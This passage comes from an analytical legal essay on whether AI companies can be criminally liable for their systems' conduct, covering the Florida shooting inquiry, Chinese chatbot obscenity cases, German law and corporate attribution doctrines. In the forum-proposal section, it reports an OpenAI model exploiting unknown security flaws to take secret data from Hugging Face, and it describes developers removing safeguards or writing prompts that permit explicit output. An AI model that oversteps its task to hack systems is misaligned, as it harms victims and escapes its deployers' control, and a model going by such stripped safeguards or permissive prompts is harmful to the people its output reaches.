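- all policies and internal training materials on users' threats to harm others or themselves, and on cooperating with the police and reporting possible crimes, from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, with the dates of any changes;
- organisation charts showing executives, directors, department heads and senior managers, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT, on three dates, the last of which is the day of the shooting;
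- everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

The charts and staff lists would help prosecutors find a human defendant. The policies would show what employees were supposed to do when a user seemed dangerous. But the published list does not include test results, risk assessments or launch approvals, the records most likely to show that someone knew ChatGPT might give such answers and released it anyway.

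OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company says it shared information with the police on its own initiative. The public availability of the information is not a complete defence, because a person can be an accomplice even if the help they gave was easy to find elsewhere. A lookout who reports that the street is empty is an accomplice even though anyone could have seen it. But if ChatGPT answered as a reference book would, it is harder to argue that anyone at OpenAI meant to help a killer.

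Lawyers interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought charges would most plausibly rest on recklessness or negligence. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said a more compelling case would probably involve internal documents showing that OpenAI recognised the risks and perhaps failed to take them seriously. He said a conviction without such documents was possible in theory but would be difficult in practice. According to the article, charges of this kind are often misdemeanours, but Florida's offence of manslaughter by culpable negligence is a felony. Prosecutors using it would not have to prove that anyone wanted the shooting, but they would still have to prove that OpenAI's conduct caused deaths that Ikner allegedly chose to inflict.

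The investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier also called for new penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). He is also suing OpenAI in a separate case, filed on 1 June, in which he later sought to stop the company from developing its technology (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No criminal charges against OpenAI or its employees appear to have followed by early December 2026.

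### The Shanghai chatbot case

Chinese courts have convicted developers over the outputs of Alien Chat, a companion app whose users talked to AI characters. The Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) summarises the trial court's findings. From May 2023 the two defendants and others built the app on a foreign language model and wrote and revised its system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. They launched the app the next month and promoted it with charts of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote the characters. The app had about 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid, and took more than 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

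Police arrested the two in April 2024 after a user complained. The police could not read every chat, so they drew a random sample of 150 paying users. Examiners classed 3,618 of these users' 12,495 chats (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one obscene chat.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both defendants of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The court relied mainly on the system prompt. According to HaystackID, a legal technology company, the prompts stated that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers' review process checked only the characters' background descriptions, not the conversations.

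The defence argued that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and more emotionally satisfying, and that the foreign model tended to produce explicit replies anyway. It asked for experts to test whether the same prompts necessarily led to obscene chats. Such a test could have shown how much difference the prompts made, but not why the developers wrote them, and a written permission for explicit content is strong evidence on that point. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected that the court had punished the developers as helpers when the users faced no charges.

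The appeal court held hearings in January and May 2026. On 3 December it upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit. The Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026) recounts in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* that the authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. Police detained one defendant for producing obscene materials, and the prosecutors who approved his arrest added disseminating them and illegally using an information network. The indictment charged only dissemination, yet the trial court convicted him of production. The authorities disagreed because the developers wrote instructions and the model generated the chats, so it was unclear whether the developers had made the material or only supplied it.

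法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a similar case in which a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, considered the users' role. A former AI programmer at a large games company and five others removed a model's safeguards and sold explicit chats and pictures. The service generated more than 370,000 still images. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court held that users could choose only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output and had therefore directly caused it. All six went to prison, for terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

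These cases show that a person can be guilty of producing an output that nobody specifically chose, if that person deliberately set up the system to produce that kind of output. An American court could probably find purpose on similar facts, as one did with Backpage. But the reasoning is harder to apply to the Florida shooting. An obscene picture exists as soon as the model generates it, so the user's request is the only human choice between the developer's work and the crime, whereas a gunman who reads a chatbot's advice still has to decide to kill. Most large developers also write instructions forbidding unlawful outputs, while the defendants in Shanghai wrote instructions permitting them.

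### Germany and providers who accept a risk

German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, because German criminal law holds that only a human being can consciously decide to break the law. Regulators can fine a company whose managers commit crimes, but prosecutors must find a person to convict. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, examined who that person would be when a user generates child abuse images with an AI model. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed hypothetical scenarios written by computer scientists, then met to settle their disagreements. The scenarios differed in features such as the model's purpose, its safeguards and whether users downloaded it or reached it online.

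The study concludes that the user is normally the principal and that the person responsible for the model, which for a company is its legal representative, may be guilty of aiding. It says at one point that employees such as developers would not be liable, but later warns that any contributor whose actions enabled the misuse might be. The later statement is the safer guide for an engineer who knowingly helps.

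This offence requires intention, but German law defines intention broadly enough to include conditional intent, where a person recognises that a crime may result and accepts it. Someone who recognises the same risk but seriously trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent. A provider can therefore be guilty without wanting any user to make such images, which American courts would not usually allow.

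Safeguards are the main evidence of which side of that line a provider is on. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think a conviction for aiding is unlikely if the safeguards were state of the art and reduced the risk to a tolerable level. Missing or outdated safeguards may suggest that the provider accepted the risk. If users download a model, its safeguards must be up to date when they download it, even if the provider published the model much earlier. For an online service, the safeguards must be up to date each time a user makes a request.

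The study warns that terms of use forbidding such images may help prosecutors, because they show that the provider foresaw the danger. But conditional intent also requires that the provider accepted the danger, and a ban backed by working filters suggests that the provider was trying to prevent the crime. Acceptance is easier to infer when nobody enforces the ban. The study also argues that providers with technical expertise can hardly claim to trust that nobody will misuse their models. Taken far enough, this argument would make every informed provider a potential criminal, so much depends on which risks courts consider tolerable.

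No court has tested this analysis, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider in Germany. As a warning, they cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach child abuse images through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year.

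### How one person's guilt becomes the company's

American lawyers call the rule in *New York Central* respondeat superior. It makes a company answer for crimes its employees commit at work and partly for its benefit. The rule applies whatever the employee's rank and, in federal courts, even if the company forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel's purchasing agent threatened to take business away from a supplier, against company policy and his manager's orders, and the appeal court still upheld the company's conviction. But for serious crimes, states that follow the Model Penal Code generally require that the board or a high-ranking manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

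Under the identification doctrine, English law long held that a company had a guilty mind only if one of the few very senior people who were its "directing mind and will" had one. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price and then ran out of the cheaper packets. An assistant put out full-price ones, and the branch manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if it could show that the fault was another person's and that the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords accepted this defence because the manager of one shop among hundreds counted as "another person" rather than as Tesco itself.

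The doctrine favoured large companies. In a two-person firm, such as a small chatbot start-up, both people are probably the directing mind. In a company with thousands of employees, the directors may know nothing about the decision that caused the harm.

Parliament relaxed the test in section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made a company guilty of fraud and other listed economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The change dates from 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since replaced it with the same rule for every offence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in actually managing them. The law firm CMS expects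 this to depend on what people do, not on their job titles (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). The head of a major AI product would very likely qualify.

The new rule widens the group of people whose crimes can be attributed to the company, but one of them must still commit a crime. CMS expects few prosecutions, partly because senior managers rarely commit crimes. If a senior manager ordered staff to use an AI agent to break into a competitor's computers, the company would now be guilty under the Computer Misuse Act along with the manager.

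### The launch case under each rule

In the invented launch case, the senior vice-president approved the assistant without knowing its 0.3% failure rate, and a flagged user later used its advice to kill someone. None of the four employees intended to help him, so none is an accomplice to murder. Even if one were, an English court wouldn't convict the company of murder, because the only sentence is life imprisonment.

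Respondeat superior would let American prosecutors hold the company responsible for a crime committed by any of the four employees, however junior. Reckless homicide requires that at least one of them both knew of the risk and unjustifiably took it, and none did both. The company is therefore not guilty unless a court adds its employees' knowledge together. Prosecutors would have a stronger case in a state where criminal negligence is enough for homicide, but they would still have to show that the senior vice-president's carelessness was gross and that it caused the death even though the user chose to inflict it.

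The identification doctrine fails for the same reason, and perhaps also because a senior vice-president of a large company may not be its directing mind. The senior manager rule solves only the second problem, since someone with the power to approve a major launch is almost certainly a senior manager.

Suppose the summary had included the failure rate and the missing filter, and the senior vice-president had launched anyway. In an American state with a causation rule like Michigan's, the senior vice-president might then be guilty of a crime of recklessness, which a court could attribute to the company under respondeat superior. In England there would probably still be no crime to attribute, because recklessness is not enough to make the senior vice-president an accomplice, and under *Kennedy* the killer's free choice would probably defeat a manslaughter charge. The senior manager rule would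 be more useful if the assistant had sent death threats itself, because recklessness is enough for that offence. Prosecutors would then have to persuade a court that the senior vice-president, and not just the software, had sent them.

The reason the summary omitted the rate would also matter. If the senior vice-president had told staff to keep bad test results out of it, prosecutors could argue wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. If an employee had removed the figure to get the launch approved, that employee would have known the risk and used the unsuspecting senior vice-president to take it, much as the mother in *Michael* used the nurse. If an American court accepted that argument and found that the launch caused the death, the company could be guilty however junior the employee was. In England, the senior manager rule would apply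 only if the employee was also a senior manager.

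## Treating the AI system's conduct as the company's own

In the launch case, prosecutors can't proceed against the company because every rule for convicting it first requires a guilty person. The assistant gave the advice, but it isn't an employee. Some lawyers would treat the AI system as if it were an employee, so that whatever it does in the course of its work counts as the company's conduct.

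Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, gives the fullest defence of the idea in *Employed Algorithms* (2022). The paper defines an "employed algorithm" as one that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. Under this proposal, if such an algorithm causes a criminal or civil harm, the company would be liable just as if the algorithm were a human employee.

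### Why companies need not act only through people

A company is an invention of the law and has no natural way of acting or thinking, so lawmakers had to decide what would count as its acts and thoughts. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) describes respondeat superior as a shortcut they took from the ancient law of agency, when expanding a business meant hiring people. The rules for companies have changed before. Early companies could do nothing outside the purposes in their charters, and courts thought them incapable of a guilty mind, but neither limit still applies.

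Suppose a bank's trading program buys shares based on confidential information. If a human trader did this deliberately, an American court could convict the bank as well as the trader. If the program does it and nobody at the bank knew about it or intended it, no employee has committed a crime that a court could attribute to the bank. In a 2019 summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis accepts that attributing an employee's crime to the company is enough when the employee deliberately designs a program to break the law, but expects that most cases will involve no such employee.

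Diamantis also argues that this gap encourages companies to automate too early, because they face less legal risk when software causes a harm. The argument is plausible but easy to overstate, since companies automate mainly to save money and would do so under almost any rule of criminal law. The gap probably has more effect on how much they test the software first than on whether they automate.

### Control and benefit

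Diamantis then gives two reasons for holding companies responsible for their employees' conduct. A company can train, monitor and discipline its staff, so the threat of punishment gives it a reason to prevent their crimes. It also profits from their work, so it is fair for it to bear some of the burden when they harm someone. Respondeat superior tests roughly for both, using its scope-of-employment requirement as a proxy for control and its requirement that the employee meant to serve the company as a proxy for benefit. A company can also control and profit from a program, even though the program has no employment contract.

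A control test identifies who could have prevented the harm, and a benefit test identifies who can fairly be made to pay. To assess control, Diamantis looks for the power to design the system, modify it, override its decisions or shut it down. No single power is decisive. Several companies may share control, and a company may have it indirectly if it can make another company act.

Diamantis requires both control and benefit because either test alone would hold too many parties responsible. A social media company may have complete control over its platform, but Diamantis thinks it should not automatically be responsible when a user sends offensive messages or steals someone's identity. A benefit test alone could make search engine users responsible for the company's conduct. Diamantis cites estimates that Google makes about $10 to $359 from each user, while the average user values internet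 search at $17,500. Users get most of the benefit, but it would make no sense to hold them liable for Google's wrongs.

Under the combined test, the conduct of the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe would clearly count as Uber's own. Uber designed, monitored and modified the car, could override it or take it off the road, and stood to profit from it. The test is harder to apply to the death of Wanda Holbrook. In 2015 an assembly robot at the Michigan car-parts plant where she worked entered an area it was supposed to stay out of and crushed her head. Her employer, Ventra Ionia, profited from the robot but apparently had not designed it, and may have been unable to modify or stop it. If so, Diamantis would seek to attribute the robot's conduct to whichever company had designed it or could update it and shut it down.

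In these examples, Diamantis applies two different tests of benefit, asking whether Uber profits from its cars' work in general, but whether the social media company profits from the illegal use in particular. A chatbot company collects a subscription from a killer as it does from anyone else, but gains nothing from the killing. It would therefore count as benefiting under the test applied to Uber, but probably not under the one applied to the platform. The comparison with employees favours the Uber test, because American courts ask whether the employee was trying to serve the company, not whether the crime made money. A better reason to treat the platform differently is that users write the abusive messages on a social network, whereas the company's own system writes a chatbot's replies.

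Judges largely developed respondeat superior, and Diamantis thinks they "just might spring for" extending it to algorithms. That is more realistic in federal courts than in states whose statutes define the people through whom a company can commit a crime. In those states, legislators would probably have to change the definition.

### Inferring fault from a pattern

Control and benefit establish that the company acted, but not that it was at fault. Diamantis considers respondeat superior a very poor measure of fault. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) proposed that jurors look at a company as a whole and infer its state of mind from its conduct and the circumstances, as they do with people.

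*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) applies this approach to software. It uses a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside aids to thought, such as a Rolodex or a calculator. On this view, courts should sometimes treat a company as if it "knows" information stored on its servers and "intends" what its automated systems decide. A company that uses software in employees' roles would then have the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way.

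One well-timed purchase by the trading program would prove little. But suppose the program bought shares before forty takeover announcements, each time within minutes of the confidential papers reaching the bank's servers. If human traders had done this, jurors would conclude that the bank knew what it was doing, and Diamantis thinks they should conclude the same when a program does it. An article from ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, similarly argues that companies necessarily think by means of their systems, and that automating a step makes no more difference than a cook's use of a food processor.

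This reasoning works best when the harmful conduct is frequent and profitable, but a chatbot's worst outputs are usually rare and unwanted. If a company's human advisers refused to help with 997 out of 1,000 attacks and helped with three, jurors would hardly infer that the company wanted attacks to succeed. They might infer recklessness if the company knew about the three and changed nothing. Test results on its servers could count as that knowledge, but a large developer also stores vast numbers of conversations that nobody has read. If the law treated the developer as knowing what was in all of them, proof of knowledge would be almost automatic, so it matters a great deal when stored information counts as a company's knowledge.

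### A proposal to use the AI system's intent

A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, reaches a similar result with a shorter argument. It responds to OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had exploited several previously unknown security flaws to obtain secret information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person who did this could go to prison. But hacking offences generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion.

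Under the proposed rule, anyone who deploys a model is liable for its actions as if they were their own. If the offence requires intent, the AI's intent is enough, even if nobody at the company shared it. The law would therefore treat OpenAI as having hacked Hugging Face. If Google's model Gemini were involved in a terrorist attack, a court would convict Google whenever it would convict a private individual for the same acts. The argument for this rule is that regulation works best when it makes the party most capable of preventing a harm fully responsible for it. This is close to Diamantis's argument from control, but without the requirement that the company benefit.

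Despite its title, the forum proposal is "no-fault" only in the sense that no human at the company needs to be at fault. It is attribution rather than strict liability, because prosecutors must still prove intent, though they look for it in the AI system. Suppose two men ask a chatbot which ammunition fits a gun, and both later kill someone. One had described his plan to the chatbot and the other had not. If it were a strict liability offence for a company's system to give advice that a killer uses, the company would be guilty in both cases. Under the proposal it could be guilty only in the first, because the author wants to exclude cases where the AI could not have been expected to know whom it was helping.

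### Objections from the discussion

One critic argued that if a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim intentionally. The author replied that an AI is much more like an employee than a dog. This is a fair answer for American companies, since the law already convicts them based on an employee's intent. But it doesn't justify that law, which many scholars think is too broad.

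Another critic accepted the comparison with employees but used it to argue against the proposal. If a human employee had hacked Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably not have charged OpenAI. State law seldom makes a company guilty of a junior employee's isolated crime, and Justice Department guidelines discourage such prosecutions. The critic thought prosecutors would act if the crimes became a pattern. Someone else pointed out that the employee could at least have been prosecuted, and would probably have been fired and lost access to the company's computers. This is a serious difficulty for any theory that puts the AI in the employee's place. Much of the deterrence against crimes by employees comes from the threat to the employee personally. An AI system has no job or liberty to lose, so treating the company as if an employee had committed the crime would leave less deterrence.

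The longest dispute was about intent. One critic insisted that a machine has no mental states, so a rule that depends on them would never lead to a conviction. Other legal persons, such as companies, have only the mental states of the humans associated with them. The author replied that courts needn't settle any question about consciousness. They could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, to see whether the model had registered that it was hacking. They could also examine the model's internal activity or simply judge its behaviour.

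When the critic asked what would happen if nobody had kept a log of the reasoning, the author was willing to rely on the other evidence. But if a model's written reasoning could be used to convict its deployer, the deployer would still have a reason to delete it or to prefer models that reveal less, even though such records help safety staff discover what a model is doing.

Several people feared that the rule would effectively ban advanced AI, since it may be impossible to build a model that nobody can trick into committing a crime. The author expected courts to impose moderate fines and close only the most irresponsible companies, and suggested telling judges that the law was not meant to shut companies down. That makes the proposal less alarming, but a company could not tell from the rule itself how severely it might be punished.

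Critics also repeatedly asked for a case in which civil claims and existing crimes would be inadequate and the new rule would help. The author suggested a model that steals a competitor's results after being asked to research a topic, or one that takes control of a car and crashes it into someone. The Hugging Face intrusion is perhaps the best example, because it involved a familiar crime and an identifiable victim, but apparently no human intended it. Even in that case, one commenter thought OpenAI had arguably been negligent for letting a model with known hacking abilities run unwatched for more than an hour on internet-connected computers.

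### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for penalties for companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. According to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), the proposed law could reach any business that owns, controls or distributes such a system. Control would mean having "practical control" over how the system is designed, trained, deployed or kept safe. A court could fine a guilty company, order it to compensate victims and place it under monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that a court could suspend a company's activities in the state.

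Uthmeier said that a chatbot cannot be charged but that "the corporation that designed it, trained it, and collected the subscription can". He appeals to both control and benefit. The reported test, however, doesn't require benefit, and it lists ownership, control and distribution as alternatives. Read literally, it could apply to an app store or to a website that lets people download a model.

Uthmeier's office did not publish the full text of a bill or specify what a company would have to know or intend, and no bill text appears to have followed by early December 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the proposal would attribute the AI system's conduct to the company, impose strict liability or create an offence based on what executives knew. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes Uthmeier asking what "intentionality"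 there was and how aware executives were of the crimes. These remarks suggest an interest in human fault, but they describe his office's inquiries, not a test in the proposed law.

The conduct element is equally uncertain. WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* describes sanctions for chatbots that "facilitate or commit" crimes. Without a fault requirement, the offence would also cover a chatbot that correctly told a stranger which ammunition fits a gun, if that answer facilitated a shooting.

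### Whose system is it?

To treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own, a court must first decide which company. One business may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may own the computers it runs on. The table applies Diamantis's two tests and the forum proposal to four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who has control? | Who benefits? | Who is liable under the forum proposal? |
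|---|---|---|---|
| A developer serves its own model | The developer | The developer, through subscriptions or other income | The developer |
| A deployer fine-tunes another company's model and runs it | The deployer, and the developer if it can still change or withdraw the model | The deployer, and the developer if it earns fees | The deployer |
| A cloud host rents computers to a company that runs a model | Mainly the customer, though the host can cut off service | The customer from the model's work, the host from rent | The customer |
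| A person downloads a model and runs it | The person, apart from the original design | The person | The person |

The case is easiest when a developer serves its own model, although the user may be guilty too. The forum author would hold both liable if the user asks the model to commit a crime and it knowingly does so, but only the developer if the request was innocent and the model committed a crime while carrying it out.

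Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which can weaken its safeguards. If the deployer does this through the developer's service, the developer can usually still monitor and withdraw the model, so Diamantis's test could make both companies responsible. If the deployer has downloaded the model, the developer's only control may be the design choices it has already made. The forum proposal would hold the deployer responsible either way. That gives prosecutors a clear defendant, but it is harsh on a deployer who could not have discovered a flaw in the original training.

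The power to shut a system down is only one sign of control. Cloud hosts usually have that power, because they can cut off a customer's service, but they earn the same rent whatever the model does. One participant in the forum discussion also warned that making hosts liable would push them to spy on their customers. The forum proposal does, however, hold a host responsible when it offers a model as its own service, as Google would if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware.

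Anyone can download and run a model with open weights. Someone who does so at home might face prison because an agent committed a crime that they neither wanted nor expected. Diamantis's theory offers little support for punishing them, because it concerns companies, and criminal law rarely convicts individual employers of crimes their employees committed without their knowledge. A forum critic predicted that people would set up limited companies to run their models. The author was willing to be more lenient with individuals.

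If liability falls only on whoever runs a model, a developer can avoid it by releasing the weights and letting others run them. The forum author expected many customers to prefer paying a developer that carries the risk. Both effects seem possible, and developers would probably be most tempted to release their riskiest models. Florida's reference to distributors might remove that temptation, but also expose companies that publish a model to liability for uses they can no longer stop.

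Diamantis opposes fixed thresholds for control and benefit because companies would divide their powers and profits to stay below them. A flexible test is harder to evade but also harder to predict, and unpredictability matters more when the consequence is a criminal conviction. The test also doesn't help if a system operates under nobody's control and for nobody's benefit, a problem Diamantis leaves to future legislators.

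### The launch case and the careful company

The company in the launch case trained the assistant, ran it, could change or withdraw it, and profited from it. Under Diamantis's test, the assistant's advice to the killer was the company's own, at least if general profit is enough. Prosecutors could then charge the company as an accomplice. An accomplice's help need not have caused the crime, so the killer's free choice would no longer be an obstacle.

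Fault would depend on what the user told the assistant. If he hid his plan, the assistant did not knowingly help with a killing, and the company would be innocent under the forum proposal. If he described the plan and the assistant answered anyway, it might meet the English test for an accomplice, assuming a court could find intention in a machine. American prosecutors would usually have to show that the assistant wanted the killing to succeed, but an assistant that helps almost anyone with almost anything shows indifference more than purpose. The reviewer's flag and the 0.3% failure rate would be irrelevant unless the assistant had access to them. Diamantis might reach a different answer by treating the company as knowing what was on its servers.

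The assistant's place in the company would matter too. If a court treated it as a junior employee, federal rules would attribute its conduct to the company. But homicide is mostly a state matter, and states that follow the Model Penal Code have narrower rules that would usually exclude a junior employee's conduct. England's senior manager rule would not apply to an assistant that only answers customers. Legislators would have to provide that an AI system's conduct counts as the company's, whatever the rank of the employee it resembles, and England would also need a way to sentence a company for murder.

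Suppose a much more careful competitor completed its filter, gave its executives all the test results and reduced the failure rate to 0.03%. If each company's assistant had 100,000 real conversations about attacks and failed as often as in tests, the first company's assistant would give about 300 harmful answers and the competitor's about 30. But if one of those 30 helped a killer and the assistant had the necessary intent, pure attribution would make the careful company as guilty as the careless one.

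Supporters can reply that the careful company would still be better off, because it would commit about a tenth as many offences and pay proportionately less in fines. The forum author wants this incentive. But a company with enough users would keep committing crimes however careful it was, and its convictions would begin to look like a tax on harmful outputs, when a conviction is also supposed to express blame. Prosecutors could decline to charge careful companies and judges could fine them less, but the companies would then depend on their discretion.

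Pure attribution, which ignores how much care a company took, has one advantage. A participant in the forum discussion argued that if liability depends on negligence, companies may avoid looking for risks, because evidence that they knew about a danger could be used against them. Under pure attribution, a company's test results would not make it guilty.

Respondeat superior has the same weakness, since an American company can be guilty even if an employee deliberately evaded a reasonable compliance programme. Diamantis agrees with most scholars that this is unfair and encourages wasteful precautions. He therefore uses control and benefit only to decide whether the company acted, and requires fault to be proved separately. His *Reasonable AI* offers one way to prove negligence, which is to test whether an AI system causes injury more often than humans and AI systems combined do in the same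 activity. That works reasonably well for cars, because investigators can count crashes per mile, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often people help a stranger who asks for advice about an attack. Most serious crimes also require more than negligence.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would instead use the AI system's features as evidence about the people behind it. A court would consider the system's pursuit of goals in judging human intent, its predictions in judging what people could foresee, and its safeguards in judging how much care they took. The court would then trace how developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users each contributed to the harm. This approach would distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but it would also make liability depend on human fault again, and in the launch case the person who approved the assistant did not know how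 often it failed.

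## Adding together what different employees knew

Aggregation of knowledge, which American courts call collective knowledge, would let prosecutors in the launch case combine what the evaluator, the reviewer and the product manager each knew. Prosecutors could then argue that the company launched the assistant with knowledge that no single employee had.

Lawyers use the term for quite different operations. Suppose a factory pollutes a river.

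- Adding facts: one worker knows that a tank contains acid and another knows that its outlet leads to the river. A court treats the company as knowing that acid will reach the river.
- Adding careless acts: one worker forgets to close a valve, another skips an inspection and a third misses an alarm. Each was merely careless, but a court treats the company as reckless.
- Building an intention out of fragments: one worker knows about the acid, another knows about the outlet, and a manager wants to spend less on waste disposal. A court treats the company as having intended to poison the river.

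Combining employees' states of mind into an intention is the hardest of these to defend. Asil and Wollmann, in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, note that knowledge can be added up, but that it is unclear how a court would add up the intentions of innocent employees. If the manager wants a lower bill and a foreman wants to go home early, these wishes don't add up to a wish to poison the river. Someone who intends a result also adjusts their actions to bring it about, and nobody at the factory was doing that to poison the river. Careless acts do combine to create more danger than any one of them would, but more carelessness doesn't by itself amount to recklessness, which usually requires awareness of the risk.

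Adding facts is easier to defend but also has a weakness. Criminal law blames people for acting with knowledge largely because the knowledge gave them a chance to stop. No employee had that chance if none of them knew both facts about the tank. The best reply is that the company decided how to divide the work and who would share information with whom.

### The Bank of New England case

The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a federal appeal decided by the First Circuit. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within fifteen days. Wilfully failing to do so was a felony if it formed part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than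 $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

The branch's two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, knew how McDonough withdrew his money and knew about the duty to report. An internal memo had told head tellers and branch managers to combine a customer's same-day transactions, and an auditor had discussed the subject with both women. Another teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff speculated that he was a bookmaker and suspected him of splitting up his cheques to avoid the reports.

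The court's opinion contradicts Asil and Wollmann's account of the case, in which the employee who knew the reporting rules knew nothing about the withdrawals. Their version would make the case a perfect example of aggregation.

The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew whatever any employee had learned at work, and that it also knew the sum of what its employees knew. Under this instruction, if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. But the jurors also had to find that the bank had acted wilfully. They could do so if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether the bank was indifferent, they were to consider how it had trained its staff, checked on them and carried out its policies.

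The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers but convicted the bank on 31 counts. On appeal, the First Circuit rejected the bank's argument that the instruction invited jurors to convict it for poor internal communications. The court reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their departments, so the instruction was "not only proper but necessary". It also found enough separate evidence of wilfulness in Murphy's decision not to file and in the staff's failure even to ask whether such suspicious withdrawals were reportable.

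*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) reads the decision as ultimately depending on one head teller's guilt, and so as an ordinary case of respondeat superior. Its authors are lawyers at a firm that defends companies, but courts have read the decision in much the same way. This reading does not explain why the jury acquitted Murphy. The jurors may instead have convicted the bank for organisational indifference, but this can't be known because juries give no reasons. The case is therefore weak authority for convicting a company on combined knowledge alone, and better authority for finding fault in how it trained and supervised its staff.

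### How later American courts limited the rule

In 2010, the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected a broader jury instruction in *United States v. Science Applications International*. This was a civil case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The company advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials and certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it also worked with businesses involved in such recycling. The trial judge told jurors to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information" and allowed them to find, from that pool alone, that the company had acted knowingly.

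The D.C. Circuit set aside the verdict on false claims. The jury instruction allowed jurors to find that the company knew its claims were false even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court thought this came close to punishing negligence. It distinguished *Bank of New England* partly because proof of intent in that case had depended on specific employees. But it added that if a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff might be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

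A court can also combine one employee's knowledge with another's act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004), a federal appeals court did so in another civil case, *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River*. It was enough that one employee knew the facts that made the company's certification false, even without evidence that the employee knew about the certification. This is less controversial than pooling pieces of information held by different employees, because one person understood the facts that mattered.

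The clearest case refusing to add up different employees' careless acts is *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc.* (2010), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts. Julia McCauley, a nursing home resident with dementia, had tried to leave several times, and a doctor had ordered her to wear a bracelet that locked the front doors when she approached. An administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to clean up the residents' treatment sheets and deleted the order. A supervisor who reviewed McCauley's sheet in February and March 2004 didn't notice that it was missing. In April, a substitute nurse who did not know McCauley saw no order and did not check for a bracelet. The next morning McCauley went out in her wheelchair, fell down eight steps and died.

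Prosecutors charged the company with involuntary manslaughter and wanted to combine these failures with what the regular nurses knew. The court called the theory "illogical". The company could not be reckless if each employee was at most negligent, because at least one employee who acted, or failed to act, had to have the required state of mind. The prosecution could still try to prove that the supervisor alone was reckless. Some employees said they had told her about the deleted orders, but she denied it.

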